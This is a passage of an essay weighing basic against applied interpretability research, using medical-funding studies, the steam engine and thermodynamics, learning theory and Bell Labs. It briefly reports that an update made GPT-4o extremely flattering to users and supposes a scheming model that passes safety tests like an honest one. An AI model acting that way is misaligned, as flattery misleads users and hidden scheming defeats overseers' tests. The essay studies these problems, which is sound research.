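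Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies and gave up. Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose their experts or how far the experts agreed. There was also no natural limit to what counted as an essential body of knowledge. Doctors had known for some time that giving steroids to women in premature labour helps the baby's lungs, but the treatment became widespread only after researchers pooled the results of earlier trials. By that reasoning, the statistical method for pooling trials was also essential, and so was much of statistics.

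Grant and colleagues then tried a more mechanical method. For five advances, they collected recent articles, took the 5% of papers that these cited most, and repeated the step until they had four generations of papers. Between 2% and 21% of the research was basic. They were right to warn against reading too much into these figures, since they had changed the field, the selection method and the definition all at once. Their result casts doubt on the 62% but doesn't provide a better estimate. Both sides in the dispute over animal experiments still use these studies. Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010) defends Comroe and Dripps, while *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* cites the failed replication against them.

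### Patents, grants and productivity

Economists have since replaced panels of experts with large databases. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) linked 4.8 million American patents to 32 million research articles and measured the shortest chain of citations between them. A patent that cites a paper is one step away from it, and a patent that cites that patent is two steps away. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% led forward to a patent, and 61% of patents led back to a paper. The typical distance was two to four steps. Science and invention are clearly connected, but a chain of citations may not show that an invention depended on the research, because inventors may add some citations out of courtesy.

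Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) traced links to patents from 27 years of grants by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. About 10% of grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced an article that a later patent cited. Basic and applied grants did not differ systematically in their chance of being cited by a patent. This may be the most relevant result in the literature for a funder choosing between the two, though it concerns medicine and counts only links to patents.

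A link between funding and an invention doesn't show that the funding caused it, because funders favour fields that are already promising. Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) used the NIH's funding rules to get around this problem. Reviewers rank applications within scientific topics, but each institute covers a set of diseases and funds applications in order from its own list until the money runs out. Two equally good topics can therefore receive different amounts because of who else happened to apply. The economists treated these differences as a natural experiment and estimated that an extra $10 million leads to between two and three more patents by private firms. More than half of the patents citing NIH research concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for.

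Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with similar scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied mostly on the NIH. The institute supports people for five years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure, whereas a typical NIH grant pays for a specified project. The Hughes investigators published 96% more articles that reached the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more articles that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The institute chooses its people carefully, and the economists could match only on what they could observe, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if freedom makes research riskier as well as better. It is also relevant to Google DeepMind's advice to check exploratory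 projects after two weeks, since the Hughes scientists were funded for years at a time.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated the return on federal research across the whole American economy. They searched the history of federal research budgets since the Second World War for large changes unrelated to the state of the economy, then tracked business productivity for years afterwards. Increases in non-defence research funding raised productivity, mostly after eight years or more, and the implied return was well over 100%. They estimate that government research accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of productivity growth since the war. They found no comparable gain from defence research. Their figures combine basic research with applied research and development, so they are stronger evidence for public research in general than for basic research in particular.

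Recent evidence is mixed. Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Li and Sampat (2025) asked what would have happened if the NIH had been 40% smaller. They identified the grants that would not have been funded, and found that more than half of the drugs approved since 2000 had a patent citing research from at least one of them. They could not tell how many of those drugs would have been developed without the grants. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley (2025) found that NASA's spending during the space race increased local manufacturing, but by about as much as other kinds of government spending do.

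### Where the measurements fall short

These economists all measure proxies for human benefit. A patent may be worthless, and a treatment that saves thousands of premature babies may involve no new patent. In *Report Impact of Biomedical Research Slipping*, Akst describes a comparison of American medical research with its results over 50 years, in which publications increased far faster than new drugs or life expectancy. Benefit is even harder to measure in AI safety, where the aim is often to prevent a disaster.

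Tracing backwards from successes also misses failures. In *Enhancing Army Science and Technology*, Chait, Lyons and colleagues (2007) repeated the Hindsight exercise on a tank, a helicopter and two missiles, all of which had entered service. The reasons these projects succeeded may also apply to forgotten projects that failed. Christopher Potts makes a similar selection in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. To reassure his colleagues, he cites fields that people once thought useless, such as number theory before modern encryption, but none that stayed useless.

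Studies can also start with the research and follow it forwards. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) followed 101 papers, published in leading journals around 1980, that clearly promised a new treatment or preventive measure. About 20 years later, roughly a quarter had led to a randomized trial, five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of those treatments widely. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, thinks the greatest threat comes from research that was unlikely to succeed to begin with. A similar study in interpretability would take the most promising papers of, say, 2022 and check what became of each.

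Even a perfectly measured average return would help little with the choice a young field faces. The return on all American public research is an average across vaccines, satellites and many projects that produced nothing useful. The return on interpretability could be much higher or much lower, and the next researcher could contribute less than each of the first hundred did.

### Rare, very large payoffs

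Averages also mislead if a few discoveries account for most of the benefit. *Should We Abandon the Distinction Between Basic and Applied Research?* (Buck, 2022) quotes the educator Abraham Flexner, who admitted that the waste in free research "looks prodigious" but thought it trivial beside the benefits of bacteriology. He added that Pasteur and his successors could never have produced those benefits with use in mind. He was wrong about Pasteur, as Pasteur's work on Bigo's vats shows. Flexner's point about waste still holds, but it is an argument for tolerating failure, and use-inspired research needs that tolerance too.

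Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against the DeepMind team's change of direction. He wrote that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. He thought that asking researchers for a plan that produces useful results within ten years would steer them away from such breakthroughs, and that the resulting sense of scarcity would also do harm.

A made-up example shows why this is hard to refute. Suppose that a safe project always yields 1 unit of benefit, and that a risky one has a 1 in 500 chance of yielding 1,000 units. The risky project is worth 2 units on average, twice as much as the safe one, but a funder who backs 100 such projects has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. If the true probability were 1 in 5,000, the risky project would be worth only 0.2 units on average, and the funder would have a 98% chance of seeing no successes.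 A hundred failures are therefore only weak evidence about whether the risky projects are worth funding. Across a country's tens of thousands of research projects, returns should eventually approach the average, but interpretability is a much smaller field.

The same arithmetic applies to Ngo's argument. A few years of disappointing results can't refute it, but the examples of Newton and Darwin can't confirm it either, because nobody knows how many people followed their curiosity and found nothing. His argument also requires that curiosity lead to great discoveries more often than work on a known problem does. The Hughes results give this some support, but Hindsight's four bodies of science count against it, because the people who guided them knew what engineers needed.

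Nanda and his colleagues accept that basic science may produce rarer but larger benefits. They want some of it to continue, but they disagree about how much the field should do. They say the hard part is identifying the great ideas. They also suspect that too many researchers choose such work because they enjoy it, which someone could check by counting. They find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

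Others disagreed with Ngo about where progress comes from. One replied that the vast majority of it comes from people making modest improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements can reduce the risk from AI should favour them. The weapons Hindsight studied fit that description, since their advantages came from combining dozens of small advances. A rare, very large payoff can also be negative. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people.

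### What a deadline does to slow research

Large payoffs may also come too late. Medicine has the best data on delays, but *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011), a review by Morris, Wooding and Grant, shows how much the length of a delay depends on which events mark its start and end. The delays in its table range from a few years to 306, the figure for the electrocardiogram in Comroe and Dripps. *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (2025) points out that the popular figure of 17 years is an average of studies that measured different things. The median time from a first discovery to a highly cited study in humans was 24 years, and the middle half of cases took between 14 and 44. These figures include only discoveries that led to such a study. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* notes that most promising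 discoveries had not even reached a clinical trial after 20 years.

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for interpretability. Suppose the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, so most delays are moderate and a few are very long. The share of payoffs that arrive within *t* years is then Φ(ln(*t*/*m*)/σ), where *m* is the median delay, σ measures the spread, and Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to a point. If *m* is 20 years and σ is 0.85, about the spread in the medical data, then the share that arrives within five years is Φ(−1.63), or about 5%.

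A quick project with the same spread as this slow one, but a median delay of 2 years, would deliver 86% of its payoffs within 5 years. If both projects are equally likely to work eventually, and anything arriving after year 5 is worthless, the slow project needs a much larger payoff to be the better choice.

| Median delay of the slow project | Share arriving within 5 years | Payoff needed to match the quick project |
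|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5% | 17 times as large |
| 10 years | 21% | 4 times as large |
| 5 years | 50% | 1.7 times as large |

If the slow project has a median delay of 20 years, a funder should choose it over the quick one if its payoff would be 30 times as large, but not if it would be only 10 times as large. If the delay is 10 years, the funder should choose the slow project even at 10 times the payoff. If the slow project is also only a fifth as likely to work as the quick one, the payoff needed to justify choosing it is five times as large in each case.

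The choice between slow and quick projects depends as much on when AGI arrives as on how long the research takes, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive. A funder who thinks 5 years and 20 years are equally likely should plan for both. Averaged over the two cases, the slow project's results need to be only about 3.4 times as valuable as the quick one's, because half of them would arrive in time if AGI is 20 years away. So the DeepMind team can be right to give short timelines extra weight, and others can also be right to keep some slow projects going.

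The calculation is sensitive to how much delays vary. If they vary less than they do in medicine (σ = 0.5), only 0.3% of the slow project's benefits arrive within 5 years, and if they vary more (σ = 1.2), 12% do. These early benefits come from the rare discoveries that become useful unusually fast, and a median doesn't show how common those are. Medical delays also include years of clinical trials and regulatory approval, which have little equivalent in software.

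### Induction heads

A few payoffs from interpretability itself can also be traced. Potts's best-known example is the induction head, a mechanism that lets a language model continue a pattern that has appeared once in a text. Anthropic researchers described it in December 2021 and studied it in more detail the following March. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later says "Ms" again, the model can predict "Okafor". The researchers found that this takes two steps. An early component records at each word which word came before it. A later component, the induction head, finds a place where the recorded word matches the current one and copies the word at that place.

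*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits this discovery with leading to better state space models, including H3 and BASED. A state space model processes text by keeping a running summary of fixed size, so it needs less computation on long texts than a transformer, the usual design, which can use every earlier word directly.

The H3 paper, by Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues (December 2022), largely supports Potts. The researchers wanted to know why state space models were worse at language than transformers. In one of their two main tests, an artificial task named after the induction head, the model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. Transformers got it right every time, while the two existing state space models they tried scored about 36% and 7%. Fu and colleagues then designed a layer, H3, that could do the task. One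 part shifts information along by a step, so that the model can link a word to its predecessor, and another stores the result until a later word makes it relevant. H3 solved the task completely and came close to a transformer at predicting ordinary text.

It is less clear how much of this depended on interpretability. In the other main test, associative recall, a model must remember several pairs of items and, given one item, produce its partner. Machine-learning researchers had used such tasks for years before anyone described an induction head, so Fu and colleagues might have found the same weakness with that test alone. They also needed to know only what an induction head does, not how it works, although their solution works in a similar way.

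The link to BASED (2024) is weaker. Simran Arora and colleagues built it after measuring models' errors on ordinary text and finding that poor recall explained 82% of the gap between transformers and one family of more efficient models. The work on induction heads was part of the background. BASED is also usually classed as simplified attention rather than a state space model.

So the claim holds for H3 if "led to" means "helped to inspire", and the delay was about a year, far shorter than any delay in the medical data. But the benefit went to people building more efficient models, whereas the Anthropic researchers had hoped to make AI safer. Potts's other examples are similar. In 2013, for instance, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualized what an image classifier had learned, saw that its first layer sampled pictures too coarsely, and made the classifier more accurate by changing that layer.

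Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to for safety itself. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering to its users, people noticed from its behaviour. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions, without finding a circuit. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, which came within weeks of Potts's statement, is a better candidate for a success story, though it didn't involve a circuit either.

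## The steam engine, thermodynamics and levels of description

With induction heads, an explanation came about a year before a better design, but the steam engine was built long before there was a general theory of it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712, and nobody published such a theory until 1824. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) cites this as a precedent, arguing that engineers have also built neural networks largely by trial and error and that a science of them is now emerging.

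### From Newcomen to Boltzmann

Newcomen, an ironmonger, filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The engine turned only about 0.5% of the energy in its coal into useful work, which mine owners could tolerate because they had coal to spare.

In the winter of 1763–64 James Watt, who made instruments for the University of Glasgow, was repairing a model Newcomen engine and noticed how much steam it used. He made measurements and concluded that much of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which a spray of cold water cooled at every stroke. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. The first commercial engines of this kind started work in 1776 and cut coal use by about two-thirds or more.

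Watt's contemporaries disputed how much he owed to the science of heat. His friend Joseph Black, who taught at Glasgow, had found that boiling water absorbs a great deal of heat without getting hotter (latent heat). Watt noticed the effect himself when a little steam heated a surprising amount of cold water, and Black explained it to him. John Robison, who knew both men, later wrote that the condenser came from Black's theory. Watt denied this, though he credited Black with showing him how to reason and experiment. Watt was probably right, because latent heat explains why steam takes so much cold water to condense, while the condenser saved heat that was being wasted on heating the metal of the cylinder. He did need the recent idea that heat is a measurable quantity, distinct from temperature, but not a theory of what an engine could achieve.

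Steam engineers found out quickly when they were wrong. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal their engines saved, so both sides had a reason to measure the savings. From 1811, Cornish engineers published monthly reports of how much work each engine did per bushel of coal. Over the next thirty years or so, they roughly tripled the average with little help from theory, mostly by using steam at higher pressure and letting it expand further.

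Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published the first general analysis of heat engines in 1824. He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work heat could produce, and whether some other fluid might do better than steam. Few people read his book. Émile Clapeyron restated the argument with graphs in 1834, and in 1850 and 1851 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, reconciled it with the new finding that heat and work can turn into each other. James Clerk Maxwell worked out in 1860 how the speeds of molecules in a gas are distributed. In 1877, 165 years after Newcomen's engine, Ludwig Boltzmann connected thermodynamics to the number of ways molecules can be arranged.

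### Carnot's limit

An engine takes heat *Q*h from something hot, such as a boiler. It turns part of this into work, *W*, and gives the rest, *Q*c, to something cold, such as a condenser. No energy disappears, so *W* = *Q*h − *Q*c, and the efficiency is *W*/*Q*h = 1 − *Q*c/*Q*h.

Carnot imagined an ideal engine that could also run in reverse, using work to move heat from cold to hot as a refrigerator does. Suppose this engine is 20% efficient, and an inventor claims to have one that is 25% efficient between the same two temperatures. Given 100 units of heat, the new engine produces 25 units of work and passes 75 units of heat to the cold side. That work can drive the ideal engine in reverse, taking 100 units of heat from the cold side and delivering 125 to the hot side. Together, the two machines have moved 25 units of heat from cold to hot with no outside work. Heat never does this on its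 own, so the inventor's engine is impossible. The same argument rules out any engine more efficient than a reversible one, so all reversible engines between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, whether they run on steam, air or alcohol.

For a reversible engine, then, *Q*c/*Q*h depends only on the two temperatures. Kelvin used this fact to define an absolute temperature scale on which *Q*c/*Q*h = *T*c/*T*h. The limit follows directly:

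maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*c/*T*h

An early engine might have had steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K). Its maximum possible efficiency was 1 − 313/373, or about 16%, and Newcomen's engines reached roughly a thirtieth of that.

The argument needs no knowledge of molecules, because it refers only to heat, work, temperature and one fact that everyone has observed. Carnot believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, which drove an engine by falling from hot to cold as water drives a mill. Clausius and Kelvin abandoned the fluid and had to repair the proof, but they kept the conclusion that only the temperatures matter. That conclusion also applied to engines that nobody had built yet. Leo Gao hopes for knowledge this durable in interpretability, although Carnot obtained it with a false picture of the mechanism.

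### What the theory made possible

From the limit, engineers could estimate how much more efficient their engines could become and see how to improve them. Steam at ten atmospheres has a temperature of about 453 K, which raises the limit to 31% with the same condenser. Cornish engineers were already using high-pressure steam, so in this case the theory explained an improvement they had already made.

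Thermodynamics also led people to discoveries and inventions they would not have reached by improving steam engines. In 1849 Kelvin's brother James Thomson used Carnot's reasoning to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water by about 0.0075 °C per atmosphere, and Kelvin confirmed it the next year. In the 1870s Carl von Linde, a professor in Munich, designed refrigerating machines from thermodynamic principles, and the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs extended the theory to chemical reactions. Rudolf Diesel set out in the 1890s to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal. The ideal cycle proved unworkable, but his engine of 1897 turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, a much larger share than the steam engines of the day did.

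Carnot started from a practical question, but his analysis took around fifty years to shape a major new technology, far longer than the ten years that Neel Nanda's team allows.

### When a higher level can be trusted

Boltzmann's work explains why engineers could ignore molecules. A microstate is a complete description of a system, such as the position and speed of every molecule in a gas. A macrostate specifies only a few overall quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Each macrostate corresponds to a huge number of microstates. Coarse-graining means replacing the microstate with the macrostate.

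The microstate of 100 coins lists which coins show heads, and the macrostate is the number of heads. Only one arrangement has 100 heads, while about 10²⁹ have exactly 50. If someone repeatedly picks a coin at random and turns it over, the number of heads drifts towards 50, because nearly all the arrangements have close to 50 heads. Starting from 80 heads, for example, the expected number after one turn is 79.4. Boltzmann's entropy, *S* = *k* ln *W*, measures the number of arrangements *W* on a logarithmic scale (*k* is a constant). Heat flows from hot to cold for the same reason that the number of heads drifts towards 50.

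One can predict the number of heads without knowing which coins show them. In general, a higher-level description works only if the microstates it groups together go on to behave alike in the respects that matter. But suppose an alarm rings whenever coin 17 shows heads. Exactly half of the arrangements of 100 coins with 50 heads ring the alarm, so the number of heads, though as predictable as before, barely helps to predict whether the alarm rings.

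In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that knowing the laws of the smallest parts is not enough to work out how everything built from them behaves. He held that large systems have new properties, and that finding the right concepts to describe these is fundamental research in itself. Neural networks are an extreme case of a system whose parts are known but whose behavior is hard to explain. As Simon and colleagues point out, researchers can record every weight and activation and know exactly how training updates the weights, so networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because any parts are hidden.

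The neuroscientist David Marr described three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For the toy network that scored film reviews, the computational description is that praise counts +1 and negated praise counts −1. The algorithm subtracts 2 when it detects "not" together with "good", and the weights implement it. A different network could compute *g*(1 − 2*n*) and give every review the same score, so the computational level does not determine the algorithm.

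Simon and colleagues compare Marr's levels to a physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning. They want to develop the physics, which they call learning mechanics, and they treat interpretability as the biology. The comparison is loose, because learning mechanics mostly describes how training produces a network, while Marr's levels all describe a finished system. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic also now works at several levels of abstraction, but it studies the model's cognition.

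### Scaling laws

Researchers in several programmes hope to find macrostates for neural networks. The best-established laws concern the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. As the amount of training data *P* grows, the loss falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks like *P*^(−α). If α is 0.1, ten times as much data leaves 79% of that part. Similar laws hold for model size and computing power, and developers use them to plan very large training runs. But researchers found these laws by measurement, as Boyle found his, and for years nobody could derive the exponents.

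*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives α for the case where the amount of training data limits performance. The correlation between two words (strictly, tokens) that are *n* places apart weakens like *n*^(−β). Estimating it from *P* words gives an error of about 1/√*P*, so a model can learn to use context only up to a distance of about *P*^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty about the next word, given the previous *n* words, falls towards its floor like *n*^(−γ). Substituting that distance for *n* gives α = γ/(2β).

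The formula closely matched the losses of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models that the team trained from scratch on short synthetic stories and on Wikipedia articles. It has no adjustable parameters, but its prediction still depends partly on neural networks, because the researchers estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models. Nobody has yet shown that it holds for the largest models. Simon and colleagues cite this result as progress but write that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings.

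Training also follows some simple laws. The learning rate η sets the size of each training step, and the sharpness is the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. In a simple bowl-shaped valley, if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. When researchers train ordinary image classifiers on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising, but they can't yet fully explain why it rises.

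### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which grew out of Sumio Watanabe's work, studies how many settings of a network's weights do a task almost equally well. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. As ε gets smaller, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's loss shrinks like ε^λ. If a network has two weights, *u* and *v*, and its loss is *u*² + *v*², the settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other, so these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = ½. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that the data constrain fewer directions in weight space.

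The theory predicts that when two solutions have the same loss on *n* training examples, Bayesian learning will favour the one with the lower λ, by odds of roughly *n* to the power of the difference in λ. Ordinary testing could not predict this. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) tested the prediction on small networks that judge whether brackets are correctly nested. The networks could reach perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by only counting whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers used the theory to choose extra training examples that should raise λ for the nesting rule, and all 100 networks trained with them learned to count. They chose another set to favour nesting, and average accuracy on the cases that separate the two rules rose from 31% to 50%. But this set had lowered λ for nesting, rather than raising it for counting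 as they intended.

In a language model with 3 million parameters, Wang and Murfet made induction heads form faster, or almost prevented them from forming, by changing how much weight training gave to certain words. They note that the theory describes Bayesian learning, and that ordinary training may not follow it.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used standard interpretability methods to find a circuit for closing brackets in Pythia-1B. They then estimated λ for each of the model's 144 components and compared that ranking with a ranking by the effect of removing each component. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial bracket sequences, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit. Where the model's predictions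 stayed nearly unchanged, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate theory adds. Other researchers have used such methods on models with up to 9 billion parameters, but without a known circuit to check the results against.

### Computational mechanics

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* mentions computational mechanics and singular learning theory as routes to full understanding. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), the central idea of computational mechanics goes back to work by Crutchfield and Young in 1989. They grouped all histories that lead to the same predictions, a coarse-graining chosen to keep all the information useful for prediction.

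Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. After three heads in a row, the probability that it is two-headed is 8/9. A tail at any point makes this probability zero, so a perfect predictor could discard everything else about the sequence. A belief state is a set of such probabilities, one for each hidden state that the data source might be in. According to the theory, a network trained to predict should represent the belief state. The theory also specifies the geometric pattern that the belief states should form.

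Researchers first found such a pattern in a small transformer in 2024. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for it in six open models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fed each model long sequences of letters from 40 artificial sources, most of them newly designed so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Setting the probed part of the activations to the correct belief state left the models' predictions about as good as before, while setting it to an unrelated one made them much worse.

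This is a strong result because the researchers knew from the theory what to look for before they looked, but it depends on knowing the source. Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, and they could calculate the correct beliefs because they had written down the hidden states. Nobody can write down all the hidden states behind the text on the internet. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid eight states in more ordinary text, and a model trained on that text tracked them, though more noisily than an ideal observer would.

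### Statistical physics

Other researchers apply the mathematics of gases and magnets more directly. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews methods including mean-field theory, which replaces the individual neurons of a very wide network with a distribution over the whole population. This approach has already been useful. Using a theory of how networks behave as their width grows, developers can work out how to scale the learning rate, so that they can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. Like H3, this helps people build models more than it helps them make models safe.

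Other predictions concern much simpler networks. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) describes a theory of basic multi-layer networks trained on artificial tasks, in which the training data tightly constrain the parameters near a network's input and output but leave those in the middle largely free. If the same were true of real language models, some details of their middle layers might not be worth explaining.

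PrincInt, an organization that brings physicists into AI safety, held a workshop on these ideas in April 2026. The workshop's retrospective, *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, presents the long-term goal as high-confidence statistical guarantees about what models can do and how they fail. One speaker, Indranil Halder, had used a model of disordered magnets to derive how the success of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) grows with the number of attempts. Another, Gaia Grosso, was adapting a particle physics method for finding rare events so that it could detect unusual internal states in a deployed model. Most of the organizer's takeaways were about people, including that participants from different fields lacked a shared language and that many discussions turned into seminars.

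### Networks are not gases

The molecules of a gas are interchangeable, and a litre of air contains more than 10²² of them, so random variations almost cancel out. A gas at equilibrium also retains no trace of how it got there. In a neural network, swapping two weights may break a circuit, and the purpose of training is to leave traces of particular data in particular weights.

For safety, the important mechanism may be a detail that the average hides, as the number of heads hides the result of coin 17. If a hidden mechanism activated on one word in ten million and increased the loss there by 5 units, the average loss would rise by 0.0000005. That is too small to detect with any scaling law, even if the mechanism did something disastrous.

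Steam engineers had a similar problem with boilers. An engineer can use thermodynamics to calculate how much energy a boiler holds, but not to predict which seam will split. Boilers usually burst because of particular faults, such as corroded plates, and engineers reduced deaths through inspections, pressure tests and construction codes for boilers. Thermodynamics was already a mature science when the first American national code appeared in 1915, ten years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people.

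Defenders of learning mechanics can reply that its laws could describe training, which is similar across many networks, without describing each network in detail. Those laws could then predict which kinds of mechanism tend to form. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point. The researchers admit that how alike networks look inside depends partly on the measure used. They also accept that learning mechanics works at too low a level to explain what a model's concepts mean, and they expect interpretability to provide that explanation.

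Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment is the best example of what such laws could offer. The two rules, nesting and counting, were indistinguishable on the training data, as an honest model and a scheming one might be in a safety test, and the theory helped to select between them. On the original data, however, some networks learned nesting and others learned counting, so a developer who knew the odds would still not know which rule a particular network had learned. Even when all 100 networks learn the intended rule, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, and the developer would have to inspect the network they plan to use.

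## Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and research inside companies

Engineers used steam engines for more than a century before anyone published a general theory of them. Researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor about two years after starting the project, and they worked out the theory as they went. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) later became almost as famous, largely for inventions that other companies sold. Much of the best-known interpretability research also happens inside companies, so it matters what kept these two laboratories going and who benefited from them.

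### From a failed device to the transistor

A telephone network needs amplifiers to strengthen signals that fade over long distances, and switches to connect calls. In the 1930s Bell used vacuum tubes as amplifiers and mechanical relays as switches. Tubes were bulky and burned out, and relays were slow. The physicist William Shockley later recalled that soon after he arrived in 1936, Mervin Kelly, Bell's director of research, told him he hoped to replace the relays with electronics.

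In the summer of 1945 Shockley persuaded Kelly and other managers to bring Bell's solid-state physicists together in one group. The economist Richard Nelson, in *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962), reconstructed what happened next from laboratory records and conversations with Bell's scientists. The group had about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists. Probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors.

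Semiconductors such as germanium and silicon conduct electricity, but less well than metals do. Electrons, which are negative, can carry the current, and so can holes, which are gaps left by missing electrons and behave like positive charges. Adding traces of other elements makes one carrier more common than the other, electrons in n-type material and holes in p-type. Alan Wilson's 1931 quantum theory implied that both carriers are always present, but physicists thought almost entirely about the more common kind.

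Shockley's first promising design used an electric field to draw extra electrons into a thin piece of semiconductor, so that it would carry more current. A weak signal could then control a stronger one. He calculated that this should work, but in experiments the effect was about a thousandth of the predicted size and sometimes went in the wrong direction. John Bardeen, a theorist who had just joined the group, suggested that the extra electrons were getting trapped at the surface, leaving very few to carry current.

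Bardeen and Walter Brattain, an experimenter, then studied the surface to test this explanation and find a way around the trapping. In December 1947 they put two metal contacts very close together on a germanium crystal and found that current through one contact increased the current through the other. The device, later called the point-contact transistor, was an amplifier, but it didn't work the way Shockley's design was supposed to. The first contact put holes into n-type germanium, where holes are the minority charge carriers, and the second collected them.

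Once the group saw that minority carriers mattered, Shockley designed a better device on paper. His junction transistor has a thin p-type layer between two n-type layers. A small voltage lets electrons from one n-type layer enter the middle layer, where they are the minority, and most cross it before they meet a hole. If 99 out of 100 get across, a current of 1 unit into the middle layer controls a current of 99 units on the far side. Bell's metallurgists had to learn to make purer, more regular crystals, and the first reliable junction transistors date from 1951. Bardeen, Brattain and Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics.

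This history gives some support to both sides of the dispute in interpretability. For 16 years physicists had a theory containing most of what they needed, and they noticed the missing piece only after trying to build something. This is what Neel Nanda's team would expect. But the group also stopped to explain why its device had failed, and the explanation remained useful. Around 1960 Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng, also at Bell, got a field-effect transistor to work by growing a layer of oxide on silicon, which largely removed the surface traps. Nearly all modern chips use transistors of this type. The theory of minority carriers also carried over from germanium to silicon and helped Bell's researchers develop a solar cell. By contrast, the junction transistor soon replaced the point-contact transistor, which still had no adequate quantitative theory in 1962.

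The project would have been hard to justify by naming a product in advance. Nelson found that its early reports described its purpose as advancing knowledge of semiconductors and did not mention amplifiers. They listed other devices, such as better rectifiers (which let current flow in only one direction), as examples of what might result. If Kelly had demanded a detailed plan for an amplifier in 1945, the plan would have been for the design that failed.

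Nelson thought it mattered that the group mixed scientists who had little interest in devices with Shockley, who wanted both an amplifier and a good theory. A group at Purdue University was doing research on germanium that might also have led to a transistor, and in 1948 two physicists in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built one. Without Bell, someone else would probably have built the transistor soon anyway, so the case is better evidence of how a good laboratory worked than of how much difference it made.

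### What paid for Bell Labs

Bell Labs belonged to the American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. In 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Regulators limited AT&T's profits but let it recover its costs, including much of its research spending, through telephone charges. AT&T had almost no competitors to take its customers while it waited for results, and it kept its equipment for decades, so it could use an improvement that arrived twenty years later.

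The telephone network also gave researchers problems to work on. Around 1960, about 85% of Bell Labs' scientists and engineers developed particular devices and systems for the telephone network or the military, and the other 15%, about 500 people, did research. The two groups worked in the same building. According to Nelson, managers rarely told researchers what to study, and steered the laboratory mainly by choosing whom to hire. They hired no geneticists and few organic chemists.

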